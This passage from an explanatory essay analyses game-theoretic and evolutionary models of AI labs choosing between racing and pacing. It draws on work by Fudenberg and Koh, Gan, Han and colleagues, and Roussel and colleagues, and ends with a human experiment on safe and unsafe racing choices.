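| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.238 | Stag Hunt | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that races against a restrained rival would earn 0.417 if both firms' speeds were fixed. If the rival can respond, it starts racing as soon as it falls behind, and both firms earn 0.345. Repetition turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt in the same way, except that a racing lab in the repeated game could keep its advantage for a round.

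An instant response also protects the firm that trusts its rival. If it paces from an exact tie and the rival races, it races too and gets 0.345, the same as if it had raced from the start. At an exact tie, S therefore equals P rather than falling below it, and the firm loses nothing by trusting. But a leader can lose its lead by trusting, and a firm also loses if it finds out late that its rival is racing. Hidden development makes pacing harder to sustain because it delays that discovery.

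### Faster safety, higher risk and more patience

According to Proposition 1, faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience can each widen the range of conditions in which pacing is an equilibrium and narrow the range in which racing is. None of them has the opposite effect.

Faster safety has two opposing effects. It reduces the danger of racing, because the racers pull away from the threshold more slowly. It also lets firms that pace grow faster, so they give up less by not racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first. With a constant hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 0.345 whatever g is, but the value of pacing changes:

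| Safety speed (g) | Cutoffs | Value of pacing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 and 1.90 | 0.339 | Racing only |
| 0.2 | 0.80 and 1.60 | 0.357 | Both |
| 0.5 | 0.50 and 1.00 | 0.400 | Both |
| 0.6 | 0.40 and 0.80 | 0.417 | Pacing only |

However, faster safety progress doesn't always remove the racing equilibrium. If the hazard is proportional to D, racing can remain an equilibrium even when g is almost one, because the racers are then never far above the threshold. In the example, this happens whenever the hazard is no more than 4 × D.

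The result on risk implies that making it less dangerous to run ahead of safety can increase the total danger. Suppose better emergency measures cut the hazard above the threshold from 0.9 to 0.4 but don't speed up safety research. Pacing would stop being an equilibrium, and two firms that had been advancing with no risk would start to race at a hazard of 0.4.

Patience matters only if the hazard rises during the race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous part. With the earlier hazard of 6.41 × D, raising r from 3 to 5 lowers the effective hazard from 0.90 to 0.62. At r = 8 it is 0.41, and pacing is no longer an equilibrium. With a constant hazard, the cutoffs don't depend on r. Patience was essential in the previous section's repeated games because punishment came a round late, whereas here the rival responds at once.

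### Threats and turn-taking

In the equilibria described so far, each firm's speed depends only on the firms' current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also study subgame-perfect equilibria, in which a firm's speed can depend on the full history of play, so it can punish a rival for breaking an arrangement.

Proposition 3 concerns the simplest punishment, the grim trigger of the previous section. The proposition covers many kinds of profit function, provided that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Within that limit, the threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. It is also the harshest credible threat, since a firm can always secure the payoff from mutual racing. Firms tied at the threshold can therefore pace permanently exactly when each values pacing at least as much as mutual racing at every capability level they will reach.

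With exponential profits, this is the lower cutoff again. The threat of a future race can support pacing, but it can't extend permanent pacing to hazards below 0.5 in the example. The phrase "at every level" matters for other profit functions, because if the firms foresee that a decisive prize will come within reach at some later level and make racing more attractive than pacing, they can't sustain permanent pacing even now. The proposition doesn't determine whether they could pace temporarily.

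Permanent pacing isn't the only form of restraint, so ruling it out doesn't mean that the firms must always race. Theorem 2 shows when they must. It requires an effective hazard below the lower cutoff and enough discounting:

r + λ > (α² + β²)/(α − β),

where λ is the effective hazard. Each firm can guarantee itself the value of racing, so any equilibrium has to give the two of them at least twice that in total. Under these conditions no other course of play produces so much, and they race forever from a tie at the threshold. The discounting condition is there because profits rise steeply with capability. One firm far ahead and one far behind can earn more in total than two level firms, and if the future counts for enough, the firms might arrange to exploit this. With α = 2 and β = 1, r + λ must exceed 5. At r = 3 and a hazard of 0.3 it doesn't, so the theorem doesn't apply. At r = 5 it does.

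The second part of Theorem 2 limits the probability of a disaster by any given date in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that g is above one half, r is above α and the firms start level at the threshold. A firm that pauses hands its rival the lead, but the rival also wants to avoid a disaster and can now do so by holding back. The rival's self-interest therefore guarantees the paused firm a minimum payoff. Fudenberg and Koh then reverse the roles and repeat the argument, using each guarantee to derive a better one. An equilibrium in which disaster was very likely to come early couldn't deliver these payoffs. If the guaranteed payoff exceeds the payoff from mutual racing, perpetual racing isn't an equilibrium either.

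Proposition 2 shows that firms can sometimes do better than pacing by taking turns. One races while the other waits, then they swap, and any breach leads to permanent racing. The proposition assumes a constant hazard between the two cutoffs and requires r + λ to be less than α. The original example fails the second condition, but r = 1.2 and λ = 0.6 meet it. With these values, pacing is worth 1.43, while taking turns gives both firms more than 5. During a firm's own turn, its profit grows at a rate of 2, while discounting and hazard together reduce its value at a rate of 1.8, so the expected discounted value of that profit keeps rising.

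Taking turns is an unattractive form of cooperation for everyone except the firms. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the first turn lasts four units of time at these values, with a 91% chance of disaster. The second lasts about sixty, with almost no chance of survival. Pacing carries no risk. Taking turns pays better only because profits in the few cases where the firms survive are large enough to outweigh all the other cases. Gentler ways of taking turns may exist, but the proof doesn't provide one.

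### More than two firms

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms and don't analyse a larger number here. The effect of adding firms may depend on whether total competition increases. If every additional rival lowered a firm's profit at the same rate β, the lower cutoff for n firms would presumably be (1 − g)(α − (n − 1)β), as long as that is positive. With α = 2, β = 0.6 and g = 0.5, it would fall from 0.7 with two firms to 0.4 with three. Pacing would then be an equilibrium at lower levels of risk, because mutual racing would be worse for everyone. If the same total competition were spread over more firms, the cutoff wouldn't change.

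A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives some support for the idea that having many firms doesn't by itself defeat restraint. It studies firms that can stop only once, and permanently. If every firm immediately sees when another stops, competition advances technology only so far, and the argument extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it and have reason to follow, down to the last firm, which also prefers to stop.

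Both arguments rely on instant responses. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets a more pessimistic result from a model in which each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research and can't react to its rivals. In Gan's illustrative case, a lab would accept one more month of delay only if it reduced the accumulated hazard by at least 5.0 percentage points with two labs, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. With more labs, each takes into account a smaller share of the danger it adds and can win the commercial prize from more rivals. This result assumes that the industry's total hazard doesn't rise with the number of labs. If each new lab adds a hazard of its own, the labs may put less into research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

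The cutoffs also depend on the assumption that both firms have the same profit function and face the same hazard. With more firms, it is more likely that one of them estimates that the hazard is below the lower cutoff and starts a race, as in the one-round game.

### Safety progress that depends on the labs

In the model, safety advances at speed g whether the firms race or pause, so a pause helps only by giving safety more time to advance. Amodei argues that the risks depend heavily on what the builders do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. Anthropic delayed its next model to allow time to improve security and alignment, and a reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

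If restraint speeds up safety work in this way, pacing should be easier to sustain than the model suggests. Suppose g is 0.5 while the firms race and 0.7 while both pace. With a constant hazard, pacing is then worth 0.435 instead of 0.400, and the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The upper cutoff also falls, but only if one firm's restraint is enough to speed up safety work. If both firms must pace to have this effect, the main result is that more situations become Stag Hunts, in which the firms could pace but might not.

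If safety researchers needed the newest models to make progress, restraint would slow them down and the effect would be the opposite. People also disagree about how fast safety can advance. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even if AI accelerates the safety research. Slow safety progress means a low g in this model, which favours racing. But people who expect safety research to be slow often also think the hazard is high, which favours pacing.

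Safety progress can also make labs race faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed. Instead, they raise the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%. This is consistent with Proposition 1, which is about whether pacing and racing are equilibria, while Gan's result is about how fast labs race when they can't respond to one another. Gan's result suggests that better safety research could reduce the risk only slightly if labs never leave the racing equilibrium.

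### Profits that grow exponentially

When profits grow exponentially with capability, another unit of progress always raises a firm's profit by the same percentage, so the incentives are the same at every level of capability. Proposition 3 shows that permanent pacing doesn't require exactly exponential profits, but the two cutoffs and the result on taking turns do.

Restraint should become easier if returns diminish as AI improves. Halving both α and β would halve the cutoffs, to 0.25 and 0.5. Between racing and pacing, only pacing would then be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9. Taking turns would stop being attractive once profits grew too slowly to make up for the hazard. Development costs, which the model omits, would also favour restraint if racing cost more than pacing.

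In the model, the follower can always catch up with a leader that slows down, and no level of capability ends the competition. If the first lab to reach some level could shut out the rest, racing would become much more valuable near that level. This would work against restraint, and the condition in Proposition 3 could fail there.

### A disaster that only ends profits

If a disaster left a firm with part of its profits, pacing would be harder to sustain, because the firm would have less to lose. Concern for the harm to everyone else has the opposite effect, as Fudenberg and Koh note, and that effect could be large. For example, if two firms' profits double every year when both race and grow at half that rate when both pace, the lower cutoff under a constant hazard is about 0.35 a year. Pacing is then an equilibrium only if racing carries at least a 29% chance of disaster every year. This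 calculation counts only the loss of the business. If the people in charge thought a disaster ten times as bad as losing the company's future profits, the cutoff would be about 3.4% a year.

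## When cooperative strategies earn more than racing ones

In the models so far, each lab works out its best reply to its rivals. A lab might instead copy whatever seems to be working for others. Evolutionary game theory studies populations of players who behave like this. Each player follows a strategy, collects payoffs from games against the others, and occasionally copies someone with higher payoffs. A strategy can then spread without anyone understanding why it works.

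### Copying success

At δ = 0.75, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma gave 12 each to two labs using grim trigger and 4 each to two labs that always raced. When a lab using grim trigger played one that always raced, it got 3 and the racer got 8. If a large population plays this game in random pairs and a share x uses grim trigger, those players earn 12x + 3(1 − x) on average and the racers earn 8x + 4(1 − x). The averages are equal when x is 20%. Above this tipping share, grim trigger earns more and spreads, and below it racing does.

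The tipping share equals the trust threshold because, in a random match, the share of cooperators is also the probability of meeting one. But here cooperation succeeds without trust if enough players already cooperate.

If half the population uses each strategy, grim trigger averages 7.5 and racing averages 6. Grim trigger loses 3 to 8 whenever it meets racing, but cooperators earn enough from one another to more than make up for those losses.

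A strategy can invade a population if a few newcomers who use it earn more than the residents. In this example neither strategy can invade the other. A newcomer using grim trigger among racers gets 3 while the racers get 4, and a newcomer who races among cooperators gets 8 while the cooperators get 12.

This makes Skyrms pessimistic about how cooperation begins. In his version of the hunt, hunting deer is worthwhile only if at least three quarters of the population already does it, so a population of hare hunters stays as it is. Mistakes and experiments could move enough people to deer hunting at once, but they can also move people away from it, and only a quarter of the population has to switch for deer hunting to collapse. When mistakes are rare, the population therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare, which is the risk-dominant choice. Skyrms had hoped that playing only with neighbours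 would help, but in Glenn Ellison's 1993 study of players arranged in a circle, the population also settled mostly on the risk-dominant choice, and did so faster.

He found one hopeful exception, in which everybody plays with a single central huntsman who changes his mind much less often than they do. If the others always choose the best reply to his last move, they will probably all be hunting deer within two rounds after he switches to it. They will follow him back to hare just as quickly, so in the long run the group spends about half its time on each.

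### A race with a prize at the end

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, applied these methods to AI. In their model, two teams race to a prize worth B. A team that takes safety precautions needs W rounds of development to reach it, while a team that ignores them works s times as fast and needs W/s rounds. In each round, the teams also share a smaller benefit, b, from their existing products, in proportion to their speed. A safe team's precautions reduce its payoff by c each round.

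A team that is unsafe throughout has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If it is unsafe half the time, the risk is half as large. Others may also discover its unsafe work in any round, in which case it loses that round's benefit.

Each team always plays safe, always plays unsafe, or is conditionally safe, which means that it plays tit for tat. From time to time, a team compares its average payoff per round with another team's and copies that team's strategy with probability

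1 / (1 + e^(−βg)),

where g is how much more the other team earns and β is the strength of imitation. With β = 0.1, a team copies a rival that earns 10 more with a probability of 73%. It also copies a rival that earns 10 less 27% of the time, so bad strategies sometimes spread by accident.

In a short race, the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than b, so the small benefits and costs hardly matter. Measured in units of B/W, the payoffs are then:

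- R = 1/2, because two safe teams finish together and split the prize.
- T = (1 − p_r)s, because a racer takes the whole prize in fewer rounds, unless it has a setback.
- P = (1 − p_r)s/2, because two racers split the prize.
- S = 0, because a safe team always loses to a racer.

Comparing these payoffs gives three thresholds.

| Universal safety is | Condition | Risk of a setback | At s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
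| Better for the teams than universal racing | R > P | above 1 − 1/s | 33% |
| An equilibrium | R > T | above 1 − 1/(2s) | 67% |
| Risk-dominant | R + S > T + P | above 1 − 1/(3s) | 78% |

Han and colleagues derive the first and third thresholds, and the second follows from the same payoffs. The third matters here because, in a large population, it marks the point at which a lone safe team becomes more likely to convert a population of racers than a lone racer is to convert a population of safe teams.

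They call the range between 33% and 78% the dilemma zone because safety would be better for the teams, but imitation leads them to race. The zone contains two different games.

| Risk of a setback | R | T | P | S | Game | Tipping share of safe teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0 | Deadlock | none |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma | none |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0 | Stag Hunt | 82% |
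| 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | Stag Hunt | 43% |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0 | Stag Hunt | 18% |

Up to 67%, teams would abandon universal safety even if they reached it. Between 67% and 78%, they could keep it, but a population that learns by copying is unlikely to reach it without help. Regulation would have to be permanent in the first case, but in the second it might only have to last until most teams were safe.

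Han and colleagues simulated 100 teams, with a race of 100 rounds, a prize of 10,000 and a benefit of 4 per round. Racers took over when the risk of a setback was 60%, and the two safe strategies prevailed when it was 90%.

More competitors make safety harder, because a single racer can take the prize from everyone else. With N teams in each race, the risk-dominance threshold is 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five teams at s = 1.5, this threshold is a risk of 94%, and universal safety is an equilibrium only when the risk is above 87%. Universal safety still becomes better for the teams at a risk of 33%.

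### What the thresholds depend on

Even the lowest of these thresholds is high, partly because Han and colleagues count payoffs per round, so a team that wins the same prize in two thirds of the time earns one and a half times as much. That makes sense if the winner can go straight on to the next race. If the prize can be won only once, it seems more natural to add up each team's earnings over the whole race. Two safe teams then get B/2 each, a racer that beats a safe team expects (1 − p_r)B, and two racers expect half of that each. Whatever the value of s, universal safety is now better for the teams at any risk above zero, an equilibrium above 50%, and risk-dominant above 67%, so there is no longer a range in which everyone gains from racing.

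The model also puts conditional cooperators at a disadvantage, and adding them makes almost no difference in a short race. At s = 1.5, a racer gets half a step ahead in the first round. Its rival then races too but never makes up the half step, so the racer takes the whole prize and loses only part of b to the retaliation.

A lead of half a step out of 100 probably would not win the whole prize. If teams that finished so close together split it, a racer facing a conditional rival would get (1 − p_r)s/2, and conditional safety would become an equilibrium at 33% instead of 67%. Similarly, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond effectively because a firm that reacts at once never falls behind.

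*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) added a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies its rival. This strategy did best at intermediate risk when imitation was strong.

### Long races

In a long race, the benefit from each round matters more than the distant prize. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no chance of a racer being found out, two safe teams earn 1 each per round. Before allowing for setbacks, two racers earn 2 each, and a racer that meets a safe team earns 2.4 while the safe team earns 0.6.

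Teams earn more if they all play safe than if they all race when the risk of a setback is above 50%. Always playing safe is risk-dominant against racing when that risk is above 64%, but conditional safety, which answers racing with racing, is risk-dominant above 25%. Retaliation works in a long race because a racer can exploit a conditional team for only one of many rounds.

Between 25% and 50%, imitation can therefore favour conditional safety even though the teams would earn more if they all raced. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases. However, their payoff matrix assumes that a conditional team that starts racing in reply has no risk of a setback. If it had the same risk as any other racer, its threshold would rise from 25% to 50%, and imitation would no longer favour conditional safety when the teams would earn more by all racing. Their measure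 of social welfare is the teams' average payoff, so it leaves out harm to the public.

Being found out matters much more in long races than in short ones, because a racer who is found out loses its benefit for the round but not the prize. If the chance of being found out is 50% per round, always playing safe is risk-dominant in a long race even when racers never have setbacks. In a short race, the chance of a setback must still be above about 78% for always playing safe to be risk-dominant.

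### Losing to racers and still doing well

In both kinds of race, a team that always plays safe usually earns less than a racer it meets, unless the racer's risk of a setback is high enough. In the long race above, the safe team earns 0.6 and the racer earns 2.4(1 − p_r), so the safe team earns more when the risk of a setback, p_r, exceeds 75%. In the short race, the risk would have to be nearly 100%, because the safe team gets almost nothing when it loses.

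Safe teams can do well without beating racers in individual matches if they meet each other often enough. Suppose a few grim-trigger players appear in a population of racers, and each meets another grim-trigger player in a fraction r of its matches. The grim-trigger players earn 12r + 3(1 − r) on average, while the racers earn 4, so the grim-trigger players can invade when r exceeds one ninth. Under random matching, r would be close to zero and they would die out.

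Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle modeled how deer hunters might find one another. Members of a small group start by interacting at random, and the more they earn from an encounter, the more likely they are to return to that partner. Deer hunters learn to seek out other deer hunters, which leaves the hare hunters with one another. If players also occasionally copy the most successful member of the group, hare hunters gradually become deer hunters.

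This works only if people change partners faster than they change strategies. Otherwise the deer hunters may switch to hare before they find each other. And if people choose the best reply to the last partner they met, instead of copying the most successful player, the group splits permanently into deer hunters and hare hunters, and the two groups never meet each other.

AI labs can choose some of their partners. They can share safety research or test one another's models, and they can refuse to work with a lab that cuts corners. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence (2026)* includes shared safety benchmarks and joint red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) among its examples of cooperation between labs. These arrangements raise R for the labs that take part.

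A lab can choose its partners but not its competitors. In the Stag Hunt, a hare hunter does no harm to stag hunters who avoid him. A racing lab, however, can take customers from labs that refuse to deal with it, and any catastrophe it causes could still harm those labs. Selective partnering is therefore more useful for sharing the benefits of restraint than for protecting restrained labs from racers.

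### Rewards and sanctions between teams

Safe teams can also try to change their rivals' speed. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds two strategies to the short race, both of which always play safe. One punishes a rival's unsafe move by slowing the rival down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. The other rewards a rival's safe move by speeding the rival up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the team that takes it.

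Punishment can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the racer. In a race of 100 rounds at s = 1.5, slowing both teams by 0.75 lowers the risk-dominance threshold for safety from 78% to 67%. Slowing both by 1.5 or more lowers it to 33%, which eliminates the dilemma zone, because neither team can then finish. A team that races against a punisher earns nothing, while two punishers have nobody to punish and split the prize as usual.

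Punishment can go too far when it slows the racer a lot and the punisher only a little. Suppose it cuts the racer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.9. The punisher now wins the race, so punishers take over whatever the risk of a setback. At a 20% risk, teams in a population of punishers earn 0.5 each, while racers would have earned 0.6. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, because the punishment suppresses speed that would have left the teams better off. How much a regulator should worry about this depends on how valuable it is to finish early. If the teams' earnings are added up over the whole race, two safe teams get 0.5B each and two racers expect 0.4B each, so slowing the racers down loses nothing.

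Rewards avoid this problem in the model. If each reward adds s_β to the rival's speed and takes s_α from the giver's, the rewarding strategy is risk-dominant against racing above

1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

A reward that adds 1 to the recipient's payoff and takes 0.5 from the giver's lowers the threshold to 67%. But teams do better if they play safe and accept rewards without giving any, so rewarders soon lose ground to them. Racers can then invade these teams, and rewarders can invade the racers. Rewarders are always rare, but they make safety more common by repeatedly displacing racers. In the low-risk range, they don't reduce racing.

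Punishment usually reduces racing more than rewards do, except when a reward slows the giver considerably but speeds up the recipient far more. When both strategies are available, punishment tends to prevail because punishers accept rewards without giving any. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards while the risk of a technology is unclear, and sanctions once the risk is known to be high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

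That advice makes sense when the developer bears the setbacks. If an unclear risk includes a catastrophe for everyone, slowing a safe technology may be a much smaller mistake than rewarding too little caution. Rewards in this model also make safe teams faster, which helps only if their precautions keep up.

### A handful of labs

The model simulates 100 teams, far more than the number of frontier labs. *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, which some of the model's creators wrote for The Conversation, describes AI development as hundreds of races with different goals. A model of imitation seems to fit that whole field better than it fits the few companies at the frontier.

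Safe labs must make up a larger share of a small group than of a large one before they earn more than racers, because a lab can't play against itself. When the risk of a setback is 80%, that share is 43% in a large population. With five labs, each playing the two-team race against every other, three safe labs (60%) still earn slightly less than the two racers, 0.25 against 0.26. Safe labs earn more only when four of the five are safe.

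Labs can also abandon restraint by imitating others, even when calculating their own payoffs would lead them to keep it. Suppose the risk is 70% and one of five safe labs starts to race. Its average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so racing was a mistake. But the other four labs' average payoffs fall further, to 0.375, because each now loses one race in four. The racer therefore earns the most, and a lab that copies the top earner will race too. Labs that judge themselves by their rank, or whose investors do, can make the same mistake.

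It isn't clear what frontier labs would copy. They can imitate the release schedules or spending of companies that are growing, but there are no earlier races to superintelligence to show them which strategy wins. Labs can also reason about situations nobody has been in before, which the teams in these models never do. Selection may still operate through investors. If they move their capital to whichever lab is growing fastest, racing will spread through the industry even if no lab changes its strategy.

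### Private setbacks and shared catastrophes

In Han and colleagues' main model, a setback hurts only the team that took the risk. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* defends this approach by arguing that AI developers face more individual risks than the parties to a problem like climate change. That is plausible for a security breach or a failed product. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was a setback of this kind.

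Han and colleagues also tested a shared risk, in which a disaster takes some or all of the safe team's earnings as well. This left the thresholds for short races unchanged. But in the model, no team can end up worse off than if it had never competed. A disaster can only take what a team has earned, and a safe team that loses a short race has earned almost nothing.

The three thresholds are much lower if a disaster can do more damage than that. Suppose that whenever the winner has raced, a disaster occurs with probability p_r and both teams lose nine times the prize. At s = 1.5, the thresholds fall from 33%, 67% and 78% to about 2%, 7% and 11%. Safe teams benefit because they avoid the disaster whenever they meet each other.

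A catastrophe that struck every lab in the world would remove that advantage. It would lower all payoffs by the same amount, leaving the gap between racers and safe labs unchanged, and imitators respond only to that gap. The threshold for risk dominance would therefore return to 78%. Tan's cancellation applied only when the rival was already racing, whereas imitators ignore the catastrophe in every case. Imitators also learn from what has already happened to others, and a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it.

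## Labs that are ahead and labs that are behind

When one lab is ahead, it will probably win even if both slow down, while the lab behind will probably lose unless it takes a risk that the leader declines. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues analyse how this difference affects the prospects for restraint. In their game, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe.

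### A model with a leader and a laggard

The model has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and other resources. It is 0 when the players are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both players. At C = 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
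- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the winner harder to predict.

The risk of catastrophe is fixed at 15% if the winner has raced and at zero if the winner has paused. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% gave a catastrophe on this scale at least a 10% chance.

In this model, somebody still wins if both players pause, and each player's chance of winning is the same as if both had raced. Mutual restraint therefore means finishing the race slowly and safely. That is closer to pacing than to Papenhausen's version, in which nobody builds superintelligence.

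When both players do the same thing, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). With σ = 0.1 and a lead of 0.1, that is 73%. If the leader races while the laggard pauses, its chance rises to 92%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe, and each catastrophe costs it both the win and C. The leader does better to match a pause when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.

Here s = 0.85 is the probability that a racer's AI stays under control, and B = (1 − s)/σ reflects the speed gained by cutting corners. With W = 1, the right side is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.269 − 1 = 0.39, so the leader will match a pause even if it thinks a catastrophe is only 40% as bad as winning is good.

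The laggard's threshold uses P instead of 1 − P, which raises it to 2.79. The laggard has more to gain by racing alone, because doing so increases its chance of winning from 27% to 62%.

Each player also has a higher threshold, above which it pauses even if its rival races. With a lead of 0.1, this threshold is 4.31 for the leader and 13.4 for the laggard. Comparing the four thresholds gives four cases, which Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds. The table shows the values of C that produce each world when W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

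| Lead (Δ) | Preemption: both race | Trust: both pause or both race | Subversion: leader pauses, laggard races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | never | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

Only the Trust game is a Stag Hunt. The Preemption game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when the players are level. But when one player has a lead of 0.1 and C is between 0.39 and 2.79, the leader would pause if the laggard did, while the laggard would race even if the leader paused. The leader therefore races too, as the more cautious lab did when two labs disagreed about the risk.

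A small lead makes mutual restraint harder to achieve but more secure once C is high enough. If neither lab is ahead, both can pause once C reaches 1.59, but they could also both race at any value up to 8.86. With a lead of 0.1, C must be at least 2.79 for both to pause, but above 4.31 the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too. Once the leader's chance of winning an even race passes about 79%, the Trust range disappears.

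### Who needs the trust

Within the Trust range, the two players need very different amounts of trust. The table gives the trust threshold at C = 3 and at C = 4, which corresponds to the running example from earlier sections (winning is worth 10, losing −10 and catastrophe −90).

| | Level players | Leader, ahead by 0.1 | Laggard, behind by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 3 | 48% | 17% | 86% |
| C = 4 | 31% | 3% | 49% |

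At C = 3, labs that are level can each pause if they think their rival is about 50% likely to pause too. When one lab has a lead of 0.1, it needs hardly any confidence that the laggard will pause, but the laggard must be 86% sure that the leader will. Reassurance therefore helps most when it comes from the leader. The laggard has some reason to believe it, because the leader gains so little by racing alone.

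Evenly matched players need less trust here than in Papenhausen's model, where the threshold at a 15% risk was 63%. A lab that raced alone was certain to win in that model but wins 82% of the time in this one, so a player that pauses alone still has a chance of winning.

### When the leader pauses alone

In Subversion, trust makes no difference. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and C is 2. Racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which the laggard considers worth the risk. The leader knows this and pauses anyway, because it still wins 62% of the time and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%.

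The leader's restraint is useful here, but it isn't part of a bargain, and no promise from the leader will stop the laggard. The laggard would pause too if the prize for winning were smaller, so that a safe loss was worth a little over a third of a safe win. This is an argument for agreeing to share the benefits of AI, as in Tan's proposed windfall clause, and the laggard is the player whose behaviour the agreement would change.

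In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader does the opposite. It waits for its rival when its lead is small and races when its lead is large. The results differ because a lead in their model brings in profit every day, so waiting gives up income. In this model, a lead matters only because it makes winning more likely, and a leader far enough ahead can pause and still expect to win. A real lab's lead does both, so which result applies depends on whether the lab is defending its sales or trying to win the race.

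### From states to labs

Roussel and colleagues justify modeling only two players by noting that a few countries hold most of the necessary computing power and talent. That reasoning doesn't apply to labs, since more than two are at the frontier, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a pause. The algebra still applies, because it requires only that one player is more likely to win and that a catastrophe hurts both. But W and C would be different for companies.

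For a company that cares only about its own value, the worst outcome is to be worth nothing, so C is 0. If the labs are level, such a company will match a rival's pause only if coming second is worth at least 61% as much as coming first. If one lab leads by 0.1, this threshold falls to 28% for the leader and rises to 74% for the laggard. Second place can be very profitable in a growing market, so these figures are not absurd unless one lab expects to shut out the rest.

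Gan's model of competing labs also suggests that racing adds risk mainly because labs compete for position. Removing the contest for the commercial prize closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a coordinated pace, even if the labs still ignore the danger they pose to one another. Labs in the model also slow to the coordinated pace if each immediately publishes its capability findings, because none can then get ahead. But publishing everything would also help anyone outside the group who wanted to race.

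Uncertainty favours restraint in the model. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins, and σ determines only how much a lead or extra speed affects who it is. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the value of C at which level players can both pause from 1.59 to 0.76. Labs will therefore find restraint easier when cutting corners gives them little advantage. Doubt about whether superintelligence can be reached might help too, but the model doesn't include it.

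The model also assumes that both players know the size of the gap and agree on C. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. These are signs of greater concern, but they don't show whether a government that is behind thinks a catastrophe would be more than 2.79 times as bad as winning would be good, which is the model's threshold for that government when the lead is 0.1.

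### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave when they are ahead or behind. They recruited participants online and paired them to play the Safe-or-Unsafe race described in the first section. In that race, choosing Unsafe moves a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, and the race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round.

Players earned the same points per round as in the long race of the previous section: 1 each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and, if they chose differently, 2.4 for the Unsafe player and 0.6 for the Safe player. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

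Only the winner, or both players if they tied, risked losing everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A player who finished behind kept the points from each round, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The results supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses. The first was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the share of Unsafe choices was 56.4% at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. The second was that people's attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice between six gambles, would predict how they played, but it did not.

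The researchers added the 10% version later, and 64.0% of choices in it were Unsafe. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons), and it disappears in the regressions that account for participants' backgrounds. The versions ran at different times and drew on different people. South Africans made up 69% of the participants at 10% risk and 23% at 60%.

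The other findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. They come from a logistic regression, in which a positive coefficient means Unsafe was more likely.

| Predictor of an Unsafe choice | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's last move was Unsafe | 0.607 | 0.002 |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| The player's first move was Unsafe | 0.217 | between 0.05 and 0.1 |

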